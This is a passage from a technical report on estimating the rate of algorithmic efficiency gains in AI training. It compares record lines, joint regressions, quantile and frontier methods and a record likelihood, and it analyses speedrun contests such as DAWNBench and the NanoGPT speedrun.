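Companies publish their prices per token, so an analyst can build record series from prices without estimating anything. Scher did this for the same thirteen targets. The price of reaching a given score fell 82-fold a year by his weighted mean and 37-fold by the median, but the individual lines ranged from 3.4-fold to 970-fold. Since the prices are known, errors in compute estimates cannot be the only reason record lines disagree so much.

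Other price series vary just as much. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. According to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), the price per token of models at the level of OpenAI's o1 fell 128-fold during 2025.

Most of this is not algorithmic progress in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes part of it to cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Prices per token also don't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of completing whole benchmarks and found that it fell only 5- to 10-fold a year. After they restricted the data to open models and removed the effect of hardware, the fall was about 3-fold a year.

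Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for example by using far more text to train a small model than would be efficient if only training costs mattered. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that each tenfold cut in running costs takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. A model with a record-low price can therefore be among the more expensive to train at its level of capability. Scher took the price trends as slight evidence that his training figures were too high.

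## Estimates that also use models that set no record

The record rule excludes ten of the sixteen AlexNet-level models from the fit. Their compute values show how much designs from the same date can differ, which cannot be seen from the six records alone. Each of the ten also failed to beat the record at the time, which is evidence about how far the compute requirement had fallen. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

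The simplest way to use the ten models that set no record is to fit a line to all sixteen values. With preprint dates for every model except AlexNet, the rate is 0.91 halvings per year, or one halving every 13.2 months, compared with 15.3 months for the records alone. A typical model differs from this line by a factor of 2.1, so even with the extra data the 95% interval is 10 to 21 months.

This line tracks typical compute, so it shows how fast the lowest compute falls only if the gap between typical and record-setting models stays the same. Here the gap probably shrank, because the designers of early networks such as VGG-11 aimed for high accuracy, while five of the six models from 2017 onwards are networks for phones. Part of the steeper decline may therefore come from a change in designers' goals.

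This fit needs compute values for the same target, as in Hernandez and Brown's data. In most datasets, the models' scores all differ.

### Joint regression on compute and date

A joint regression gets around the differing scores by treating the score as the outcome:

S = c + k ln F + gY

Here S is the score, F is training compute and Y is the date in years. The coefficient g is the gain per year at fixed compute, and k is the gain from a fixed proportional increase in compute at a given date. To find how fast compute falls at a constant score, set the scores of two models a year apart equal to each other:

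k ln F₁ + gY = k ln F₂ + g(Y + 1)

ln(F₁/F₂) = g/k

Compute therefore falls by a factor of e^(g/k) each year, or 1.44 g/k halvings. The method needs a score, a date and a compute value for every model, but no target score or list of records. Its weak point is that the result is sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of the exponent. If g is 0.3, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the yearly reduction from 4.5-fold to 12-fold.

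#### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu brought this approach to machine learning in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, using published results for ImageNet classifiers. They model accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. The compute curve uses the same sum as above, with a coefficient of 0.159 for each year and 0.154 for the natural logarithm of compute. These coefficients give a halving time of 8.1 months. The published figure of 8.95 months is the mean over bootstrap resamples, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The mean is probably higher because a few resamples had very small yearly coefficients.

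They left out re-implementations of older networks and networks found by automated design search. That excludes EfficientNet, so their estimate does not depend on the special training run behind the last AlexNet record.

They criticize record series because the halving time depends on the target score. Algorithmic progress looks slow with an easy target, which early developers could reach by adding compute, and fast with a hard one, which might have required an enormous amount of compute with early methods. In their examples, the halving time falls from 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy to 0.67 months for 88%. But it is still 5.4 months for 84%, so most of the difference comes from the last target. The recent top models they cite reached about 87% without extra training data, so there was little evidence at 88%.

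An easy target also does not explain Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, because Erdil and Besiroglu's own examples imply a halving time of about 7.6 months at AlexNet's top-1 accuracy, which they put at about 63%. They also suggest that retraining old networks with modern software libraries makes those networks look better. That explanation is weaker still, because a faster library does not change the number of operations.

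The nine-month estimate is still in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools it with three other measures of efficiency to set a baseline for forecasts.

#### Language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a similar model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The outcome is the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

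L = (A/N^α) e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D is the size of the training dataset and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants p and q describe how quickly better methods shrink the two parts of the loss. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the halving time is ln 2 divided by p/α + q/β.

The paper's preferred version gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. The median across many versions is 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The paper labels this second interval 90% in some places and 95% in another. Its headline figure is "approximately every 8 months".

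Replacing N and D with total compute produced halving times of one to five months and poor predictions for held-out models. A compute-only formula predicts the same performance for a huge network trained on almost no text as for one with the same compute and a better balance of size and text. The simple joint regression has this flaw too, although it matters less if most developers balance network size and text sensibly.

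The paper also fitted lines directly to models near two fixed levels of performance, and got halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months. Both are much longer than the 6.1 months from the full model, even though all three estimates come from the same collection of results.

#### Three answers from one dataset

Ho and colleagues ran the simple regression on their capability scale and found that the compute needed fell about 20-fold a year, or by half every 2.8 months, with a 95% interval of 7-fold to 40-fold a year. They preferred an estimate that finds k separately, from groups of models with the same training recipe. These groups included four models each from Meta's first Llama family, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Since the methods within a family are the same, differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. With k known, each model's capability minus k ln F measures the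 quality of its methods. Among the most capable models at each date, this quality rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Llama 3.1 had a much lower k than the other two families, 0.12 compared with 0.18 and 0.20. Its k alone gives an estimate of 20-fold a year, while the others give 5-fold and 4-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the range is 1- to 50-fold.

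A third version estimates k from all the models at once and ignores their dates. This makes k too high because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and the estimate attributes the gains from both to compute. It gave k = 0.22 and a reduction of only 2.7-fold a year.

### Why compute and date are hard to separate

Developers have used more compute almost every year, so a large model is usually also a recent one. If two explanatory variables have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The errors also offset each other, so a regression that underestimates the effect of compute will overestimate the effect of the date. Both errors increase the ratio g/k, and therefore the estimated reduction.

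This accounts for nearly all of the disagreement between the three estimates. Capability among the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. If their compute doubled every six months, the long-run pace cited in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, then it grew fourfold a year, and 0.55 must equal g + k ln 4. The yearly reduction is therefore e^(0.55/k)/4, whatever method supplied k:

| How k was estimated | k | Reduction implied by the formula | Published reduction |
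|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the date | 0.124 | 21× | 20× |
| Within Llama families | 0.168 | 6.6× | 6× |
| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 3.0× | 2.7× |

The value of 0.124 follows from the published coefficient for the date, 0.37, and the 20-fold reduction. One formula approximately reproduces all three results, so the disagreement is over how much an increase in compute raises capability. The published intervals don't include this uncertainty. A variant of the third version gives 3.5-fold with an interval of 2.6 to 4.8, which doesn't overlap the interval of 7 to 40 from the simple regression on the same scale.

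Models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their date are the most useful for separating the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. Examples are a small model from this year and a very large one from three years ago, even if neither ever set a record. A commenter on the LessWrong post *revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that a more varied dataset would help substantially. Training new models for this purpose would not fully solve the problem, because techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale.

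More models don't help if developers with better methods also choose different amounts of compute. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that if the developers with the best methods in a given year also use the most compute, the regression attributes part of their advantage to compute and the estimated progress is too slow. The estimate is too fast if they use less compute. An Epoch AI newsletter says that, because of this bias, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one published estimate.

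#### A rate that depends on scale

All these regressions also assume that k stays fixed, so that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the logarithm of the measured gains to two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between parameters and data. In the experiments Epoch AI describes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The 88% is less certain than these results because it rests on extrapolating to about 10²³ FLOP from runs below 10¹⁸.

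If better methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, a record series and a joint regression measure different things. Over time, the records for a fixed target come from smaller runs, where better methods would help less, while the leading models in a regression come from larger runs, where those methods would help more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends estimating efficiency at several scales because current estimates cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

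### Keeping only record-holders in the regression

An analyst can also combine the two approaches by running a joint regression on record-setting models alone. A contributor to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress, tried this with the Epoch Capabilities Index and posted the results in an online comment:

| Models in the regression | Reduction per year | Halving time (months) |
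|---|---|---|
| All | about 20× | 2.8 |
| All except distilled models | similar | similar |
| Only those that set a record for compute efficiency at release | about 30× | 2.4 |
| Efficiency records, except distilled models | about 8× | 4.0 |

All the results use the same score, compute estimates and equation, so the choice of models alone changes the result by almost a factor of four. The rise from 20-fold to 30-fold is in the direction we would expect if the record rule favours underestimates of compute. The rise could also be real, if the most efficient developers were improving faster than the rest.

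Distillation affects the estimate much more among record-setting models than among models in general. Distilled models have a good chance of setting records because their compute figures leave out the larger model's training. If these models are mostly recent, they lower the late end of the fitted line. They would have less effect in the full dataset, which also includes many ordinary models. The comment gives no intervals or model counts. The last row applies two filters, so it may be based on very few models.

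Ho and colleagues found a similar effect with their Llama-based k. When they tracked the models with the best methods so far instead of the most capable ones, their estimate of the yearly reduction in training compute rose from 6-fold to 9-fold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

### Low-quantile lines

Quantile regression keeps every model in the dataset but fits a line near the bottom. Instead of squaring the gaps between the points and the line, it adds up their sizes and gives a different weight to each side. For a 10% line, a gap below the line counts nine times as much as a gap above it:

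minimise 0.1 × (total of gaps above) + 0.9 × (total of gaps below)

About a tenth of the models end up below the line. The method needs dated compute values for many models that reached the same target, including the inefficient ones. But an extreme underestimate of a model's compute has limited influence, because moving a point further below the line does not change the fit. Unlike a running minimum, the line also doesn't drift downwards just because more models appear each year.

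With sixteen models, these advantages mostly disappear:

| Line | Models it passes through | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | GoogLeNet, ShuffleNet v1 | 14.9 |
| 10% | GoogLeNet, EfficientNet-b0 | 16.8 |
| 20% | AlexNet, EfficientNet-b0 | 14.6 |

Each line passes exactly through two record-setting models, and the other fourteen models only help determine which two. A 10% line needs perhaps a hundred models to have enough near the bottom to make it stable. Noise also still affects the line, because the lowest tenth of noisy estimates lies below the lowest tenth of the true values. If compute estimates become less accurate over time, the line becomes too steep.

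### Stochastic frontiers

Stochastic frontier analysis, another method from the economics of firm efficiency, tries to separate noise from inefficiency. Applied to training compute, it would be

yᵢ = a − rtᵢ + vᵢ + uᵢ

where y is the base-2 logarithm of estimated compute and a − rt is the least compute needed at date t. The error v can be positive or negative. The inefficiency u is never below zero, because nobody can train a model with less than the minimum. A record-holder's low estimate can then come from a favourable v instead of a low requirement.

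The analyst can observe only the sum of v and u, and so has to assume a distribution for each, usually a bell curve for v and half a bell curve for u. The half-curve has a long tail on the high side, so the method uses the lopsidedness of the scatter to estimate how much of it is inefficiency.

For the sixteen AlexNet-level models, the scatter around the fitted line has a longer tail on the high side. The simplest form of the method keeps the line's slope and moves the line down. This gives an estimated noise factor of 1.6 and implies that the average model used about twice the minimum compute. But the long tail comes from one model, Wide ResNet-50. Without it, the high side no longer has the longer tail, and the estimated inefficiency drops to zero, which would mean that all the differences between the models are noise. That makes no sense for models with such different designs.

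An outside estimate of the noise would help more than a few extra models. If the analyst fixes the size of v using repeated training runs or the stated accuracy of the compute figures, the analyst only has to estimate u from the data. The estimated rate could still be wrong if inefficiency changes over time, for example because developers start training small models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

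### A likelihood for records

Smith's 1988 method for athletics records can be applied to models. It also uses the years without a record. For models, the method assumes that compute follows a steady trend with normally distributed scatter, whose standard deviation is σ halvings. The likelihood is then the product of the probability density of each record's value and the probability that each other model would fail to beat the record.

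Models A, C and D from the invented example at the start show how this works. A needed 32 units of compute at year 0, so its logarithm is 5. C set a record of 16 units at year 2, with a logarithm of 4. D appeared at year 2.5 and did not beat it. The likelihood is

L = (1/σ) φ((5 − a)/σ) × (1/σ) φ((4 − a + 2r)/σ) × [1 − Φ((4 − a + 2.5r)/σ)]

where a is the starting level, r is the rate, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point. The first two factors are for A and C, and the last is the probability that D's logarithm is above 4.

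A line through A and C alone gives 0.5 halvings per year. By year 2.5 that line has fallen to 3.75, so with σ = 1, D would have had only a 40% chance of failing to set a record. A slower decline makes that failure more likely, and the likelihood is highest at 0.13 halvings per year with σ = 1 and at 0.29 with σ = 0.5. The estimate depends heavily on σ, and two records are not enough to determine it.

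D's actual compute was 20 units, and an ordinary line through all three values gives 0.34 halvings per year. If the values for the non-records are reliable, keeping only the fact that those models failed to set a record wastes information. The record likelihood is more useful when an analyst can rule out a record but doesn't know the model's exact compute, for instance when its size and a minimum amount of training text imply more compute than the standing record. A model with no compute information can't count as a failure, because it may have been an unnoticed record.

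For the AlexNet series, this method uses the values of the six records and the fact that ten other models set no record. It gives 0.87 halvings per year, or one every 13.7 months, with an approximate 95% interval of 10 to 23 months. This is close to the 13.2 months estimated from all sixteen values, so most of the information about the trend remains without the ten exact values. The intervals for both estimates are too narrow if the failures to set a record are related, as those of the three ResNets probably are.

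### When the extra models help

No published work seems to apply the quantile, frontier or likelihood methods to AI compute records. Epoch AI's table of existing estimates lists only statistical models, line fits and rough calculations, though it may omit some work. The closest example is probably *Small models, big threats*, which uses a percentile of model size rather than training compute.

The record likelihood is the best candidate for a series like AlexNet's, where the analyst knows which models competed and measured them all at one target. It corrects for selection because it counts a low estimate alongside the failed attempts around it. The correction depends on the scatter staying the same over time. If later designers care more about saving compute, that change appears in the fit as faster progress. For the sixteen AlexNet-level models, the likelihood gives a slightly faster decline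 than the record fit, although removing selection bias should usually make the decline slower. A likely reason is that designers' aims changed.

Quantile and frontier methods become worthwhile with a hundred or more models at the same capability level, or with a good independent measure of the noise. There are enough language models in total, but few at any one level have a usable compute estimate.

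For language models, the practical choice is usually between record lines and a joint regression. A regression uses far more of the data, and a single bad compute figure affects the estimate less. But it replaces selection bias with dependence on k, and plausible values of k give estimates from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. A regression is clearly better only when k comes from separate data, such as training runs that use one recipe at several scales close to the target.

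## Contests that re-run every record

In a speedrun, entrants compete to train a model to a fixed target in the shortest time, and they publish code that others can rerun. Repeated runs remove most of the measurement error that affects the AlexNet and language-model series. A long speedrun also lets an analyst test how well a line fitted to the first few records predicts the later ones. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

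### DAWNBench

Stanford University opened DAWNBench in November 2017. Entrants trained an image classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, using any hardware, and competed separately on time and cost. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) reports that by April 2018 the best time had fallen from more than ten days to about 30 minutes, a factor of 477. The lowest cost fell from $1,113 to $49, a factor of only 23. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because the fastest entry spread the work over half a "pod" of Google's TPU chips, while the cheapest used a single TPU machine. Google also made one entry 1.4 times faster just by moving to a newer version of TensorFlow, the software that ran the training.

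Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, re-ran the top entries, most of them five times. One entry reached the target in only three of its five runs, and another in four. Among the successful entries, times varied by up to about 12% from run to run. If 60% of runs succeed, a developer needs 1.67 runs on average to succeed once, so the time of a single successful run understates the time needed.

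They also tested whether entrants had tuned their models too closely to the contest's images. On 2,864 newly collected photographs, the contest models did about as well as a standard network.

### The CIFAR-10 speedrun

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny labelled photographs. A second DAWNBench track set a target of 94% accuracy on it, and Keller Jordan kept that target for his own speedrun. He timed every run on one Nvidia A100 chip and required the average accuracy over repeated runs to reach 94%. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a method that roughly halved the previous best time of 6.3 seconds.

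Using the same chip for every entry can change which one looks more efficient. The final DAWNBench winner took 10 seconds on eight chips, which Jordan converts to about 32 seconds on one A100. It was a modified version of an entry that needed only about 10.4 seconds on one A100, so it used about three times as much computing time as the original.

Even on one chip, training time can fall while training compute stays the same. The last step in Jordan's method compiles the code so that it uses the chip more efficiently. This cuts the time by 14% but leaves the compute at 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

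### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan also founded, is the longest record series of this kind for language models. Entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text, called FineWeb, is 3.28 or lower. The target comes from a reproduction of the smallest, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

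Entrants may change almost anything except the text. The rules, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, require enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target. A later copy, Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, exempts entries that only make the software run faster from this requirement.

The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought the time down to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds (1.35 minutes), 33 times faster than the first entry.

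### What averaging removes

If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of

SE = s / √n

Four times as many runs halve the standard error of the average loss. When djdumpling and two classmates ran the previous NanoGPT record ten times, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.00145, so the average had a standard error of 0.00046. Their own entry had an average loss of 3.27865, about four standard errors below the target.

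They also tried stopping the old method 30 steps earlier, which saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss by 0.0038, enough to miss the target. At that rate, one standard deviation of loss corresponds to about 0.6 seconds of training, or 0.8% of the total, and the error of a ten-run average to about 0.25%. By comparison, the typical error in a compute estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" is a factor of 2.

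Small improvements can still take many runs to confirm. Jordan gives the example of a change that raises CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.02 percentage points when single runs vary by 0.14 points. A test at the 5% level needs

n = (1.645 × 0.14 / 0.02)² ≈ 133 runs

This assumes the old method's accuracy is known. If both methods need measuring, each needs twice as many runs, because the standard error of the difference between two averages is s√(2/n), where s is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs per method. A commenter on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, applied this formula to a speedrun that times each entry three times. If times vary by 5% between runs, the difference between a 525-second record and a neighbouring one has a standard error of about 20 seconds, and a 95% margin about twice as wide.

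#### The selection that remains

Even with repeated runs, entrants can try many variants and submit the luckiest. If 50 variants all have a true loss of exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 1% level is 39%. On average, the best of the 50 would look about 0.6% faster than it is. This bias would hardly affect a halving time, but it is close to the gain in many recent records. djdumpling's record was 0.7% faster than the previous one, and *Aster* (2026) lists gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% from three AI systems.

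djdumpling's group worked on a couple of dozen variants and dropped about a third of them after one run each. They later ran the winning variant 11 more times on another machine, where it still met the target with an average loss of 3.27890. The times were less consistent. The second machine took 85.9 seconds to run the previous record's code, compared with about 81.8 in the official timing, so the difference between machines was several times larger than the improvement.

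AI agents make it easier to try many variants. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 AI models on a related NanoGPT contest, some lasting up to eight days. To judge how much luck contributed to the best result, the organisers would need to know how many variants each agent tried.

### Forecasting from the first six records

The NanoGPT record fell from 45 minutes on 28 May 2024 to 31.4 minutes on 6 June, then to 24.9, 22.3, 15.2 and 13.1 minutes on 4, 11, 14 and 18 October. A least-squares line through the logarithms of these six times gives a halving time of 4.0 months. The endpoint method, which uses only the first and last records, gives 2.6 months because much of the fall came in the last two weeks.

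The textbook 95% interval is 2.2 to 23 months. The records typically differ from the line by a factor of 1.3, about as much as the AlexNet records differ from theirs. Measurement error can explain very little of the scatter here, so most of it must come from uneven progress.

The table extends the line to later dates. The last column extends a line through only the first 21 records, the latest of which is from 26 January 2025.

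| Date | Actual record | Forecast from 6 records | Forecast from 21 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | 9.8 minutes | used in the fit |
| 25 May 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 39 seconds |
| October 2025 | about 140 seconds | 143 seconds | 8 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81 seconds | 37 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The six-record forecast predicted a time more than three times the actual one in January 2025 and less than half the actual one in May 2026. It was almost exactly right in October 2025, but only because the two curves happened to cross then. The 95% range for January 2025 was 3.4 to 28 minutes, which just misses the actual time. The range for May 2026 was 1.6 seconds to 14 minutes, which includes the actual time but is too wide to be of much use.

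The forecast from 21 records was much worse. The line fitted to them gives a halving time of 1.8 months, with a textbook interval of only 1.5 to 2.3 months, but its forecast for May 2026 was 200 times too fast. The extra 15 records all came from a burst of progress, so they made the estimate more precise without making it more representative.

No single exponential fits the whole list of records. From 4 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, the record time halved every 37 days. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that it then stayed near three minutes until July 2025. From May 2025 to May 2026, it halved about every 10.6 months. From the first entry to the latest, it halved every 4.7 months on average, far slower than in the first few months but more than twice as fast as in the most recent year.

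#### Why the early burst was so fast

METR used an AI coding tool to help classify the source of each record's main idea. Most of the first 20 records came from importing or adapting existing techniques, while a third of the later ones came from new ideas. The contest started from a basic design, so entrants could make rapid progress by adding methods other researchers had already published.

The contest's halving time partly measures how quickly entrants worked through a backlog. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* instead counts from GPT-2's release in 2019 and estimates that compute fell 1.6-fold a year, or by half about every 17 months. The total gain is roughly 30-fold in both calculations, but the contest's spreads it over two years and the paper's over seven.

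The contest's second track shows the same problem more severely. It uses a larger, 350-million-parameter model and a lower target loss. The first entry took 5.8 hours. The second, in January 2025, scaled up the small track's record-holding method and took 29.3 minutes. Improvements spread over 20 records on the small track appeared here as a single 12-fold drop. The endpoint method gives a halving time of 2.8 months for the eight records up to April 2025, but 12 months if the first entry is left out.

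### Time is an imperfect measure of compute

Training can be sped up by using fewer operations or by performing the same operations faster. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* uses operation counts estimated by AI tools, and it estimates that faster operations contributed only a factor of about 1.1 to the whole NanoGPT speedup. That is hard to reconcile with some individual records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) classifies the sixth record as parallelisation, the seventh as a software upgrade and the tenth as a change of number format. Together, those three records made training 1.33 times faster. The two figures can both be right if other changes made the hardware slower at performing operations, for example by replacing simple operations with ones it handles less efficiently.

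Contests differ in how much of the speedup comes from using less data and how much from spending less time on each piece of it. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), which concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, training time fell 81-fold. The number of training datasets fell only 22-fold, so the average time per dataset must have fallen by a factor of 3.7. Some of that 3.7-fold drop could still come from fewer operations per dataset.

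Changes in how entries are timed can also hide improvements. After the 21st NanoGPT record, the organisers changed their timing method and banned a compiler setting, which raised that record from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. A newer version of the software raised it again, to 3.014. The next two records, at 2.990 and 2.979 minutes, are therefore improvements, but an analyst who applied the record rule to the printed times would discard them because both are slower than 2.933.

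As training gets faster, fixed overheads take up a larger share of the total time. The record in *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) is 306 seconds, 60% of which was spent evaluating the model. That model was already far above the target at its first test, after 100 training updates. It may have reached the target much earlier, so the record depends heavily on when the first test was scheduled.

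The dollar cost of training also depends on hardware prices. Training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall, according to figures that Willison quotes. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that the cost of each operation fell 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. A fall of that size would account for more than a third of the decline in training cost on a logarithmic scale.

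### A small target that everyone tunes for

Speedrun methods also work on somewhat larger models. The organisers scaled up a version from October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on a reasoning test while costing 2.5 times less than an earlier reproduction. On the small track, the record at that date was between 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the first entry, so some of the gain seems to have disappeared at the larger size. Even 1.5 billion parameters is tiny compared with current leading models, and Jordan and his co-organisers expect some of the techniques not to scale.

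Entrants also tune for the exact target. djdumpling found that the last 200 training steps almost entirely determined whether a run reached the target of 3.28, and that contributors had already hand-tuned this part of the schedule. Several promising changes failed partly because nobody had tuned the rest of the method to suit them. In the AlexNet series, by contrast, only AlexNet itself was tuned for the target.

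The choice of accuracy target matters here too. Jordan's CIFAR-10 methods need 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for 94% accuracy, 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for 95% and 7.2 × 10¹⁵ for 96%. Each extra percentage point multiplies the compute required by four or five.

### What a compute-based contest would record

A contest that measured training compute would need to count operations directly from the code, using the same convention for every entry. The count should include the optimiser's operations, because their number can differ a lot between methods. The organisers should report time and number format separately, because an 8-bit operation needs fewer hardware resources than a 16-bit one but adds the same amount to the total.

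The nanochat project, which trains small chatbots, already records some of the data needed. A guide on Mintlify gives an example run that used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and took 10,949 seconds to train, excluding evaluation. Dividing the FLOP by the seconds gives the average speed at which the hardware ran, so an analyst could work out how much of each later improvement came from using fewer operations and how much from running them faster.

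The rules would also have to deal with new ways to game the count. An entrant could replace calculations with large lookup tables, which use memory but almost no floating-point operations, or move work from training to testing. Jordan's CIFAR-10 method, for example, averages six predictions for each test image, which lets him train for less time. With a single prediction per image, its accuracy is 93.2%, below the target. The contest should therefore limit memory and the compute used on each test image.

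To make the records useful for estimating a trend, the organisers would test every model at the same closely spaced points in training and publish all the repeated runs. They would re-run each winner with new random seeds and occasionally check it on text that no entrant had used for tuning. Entrants would report how many variants they tried and how much compute the search used because, as METR notes, failed ideas don't appear in the NanoGPT record list. They would also report when their main idea was first published, so that analysts can separate new discoveries from the adoption of old ones.
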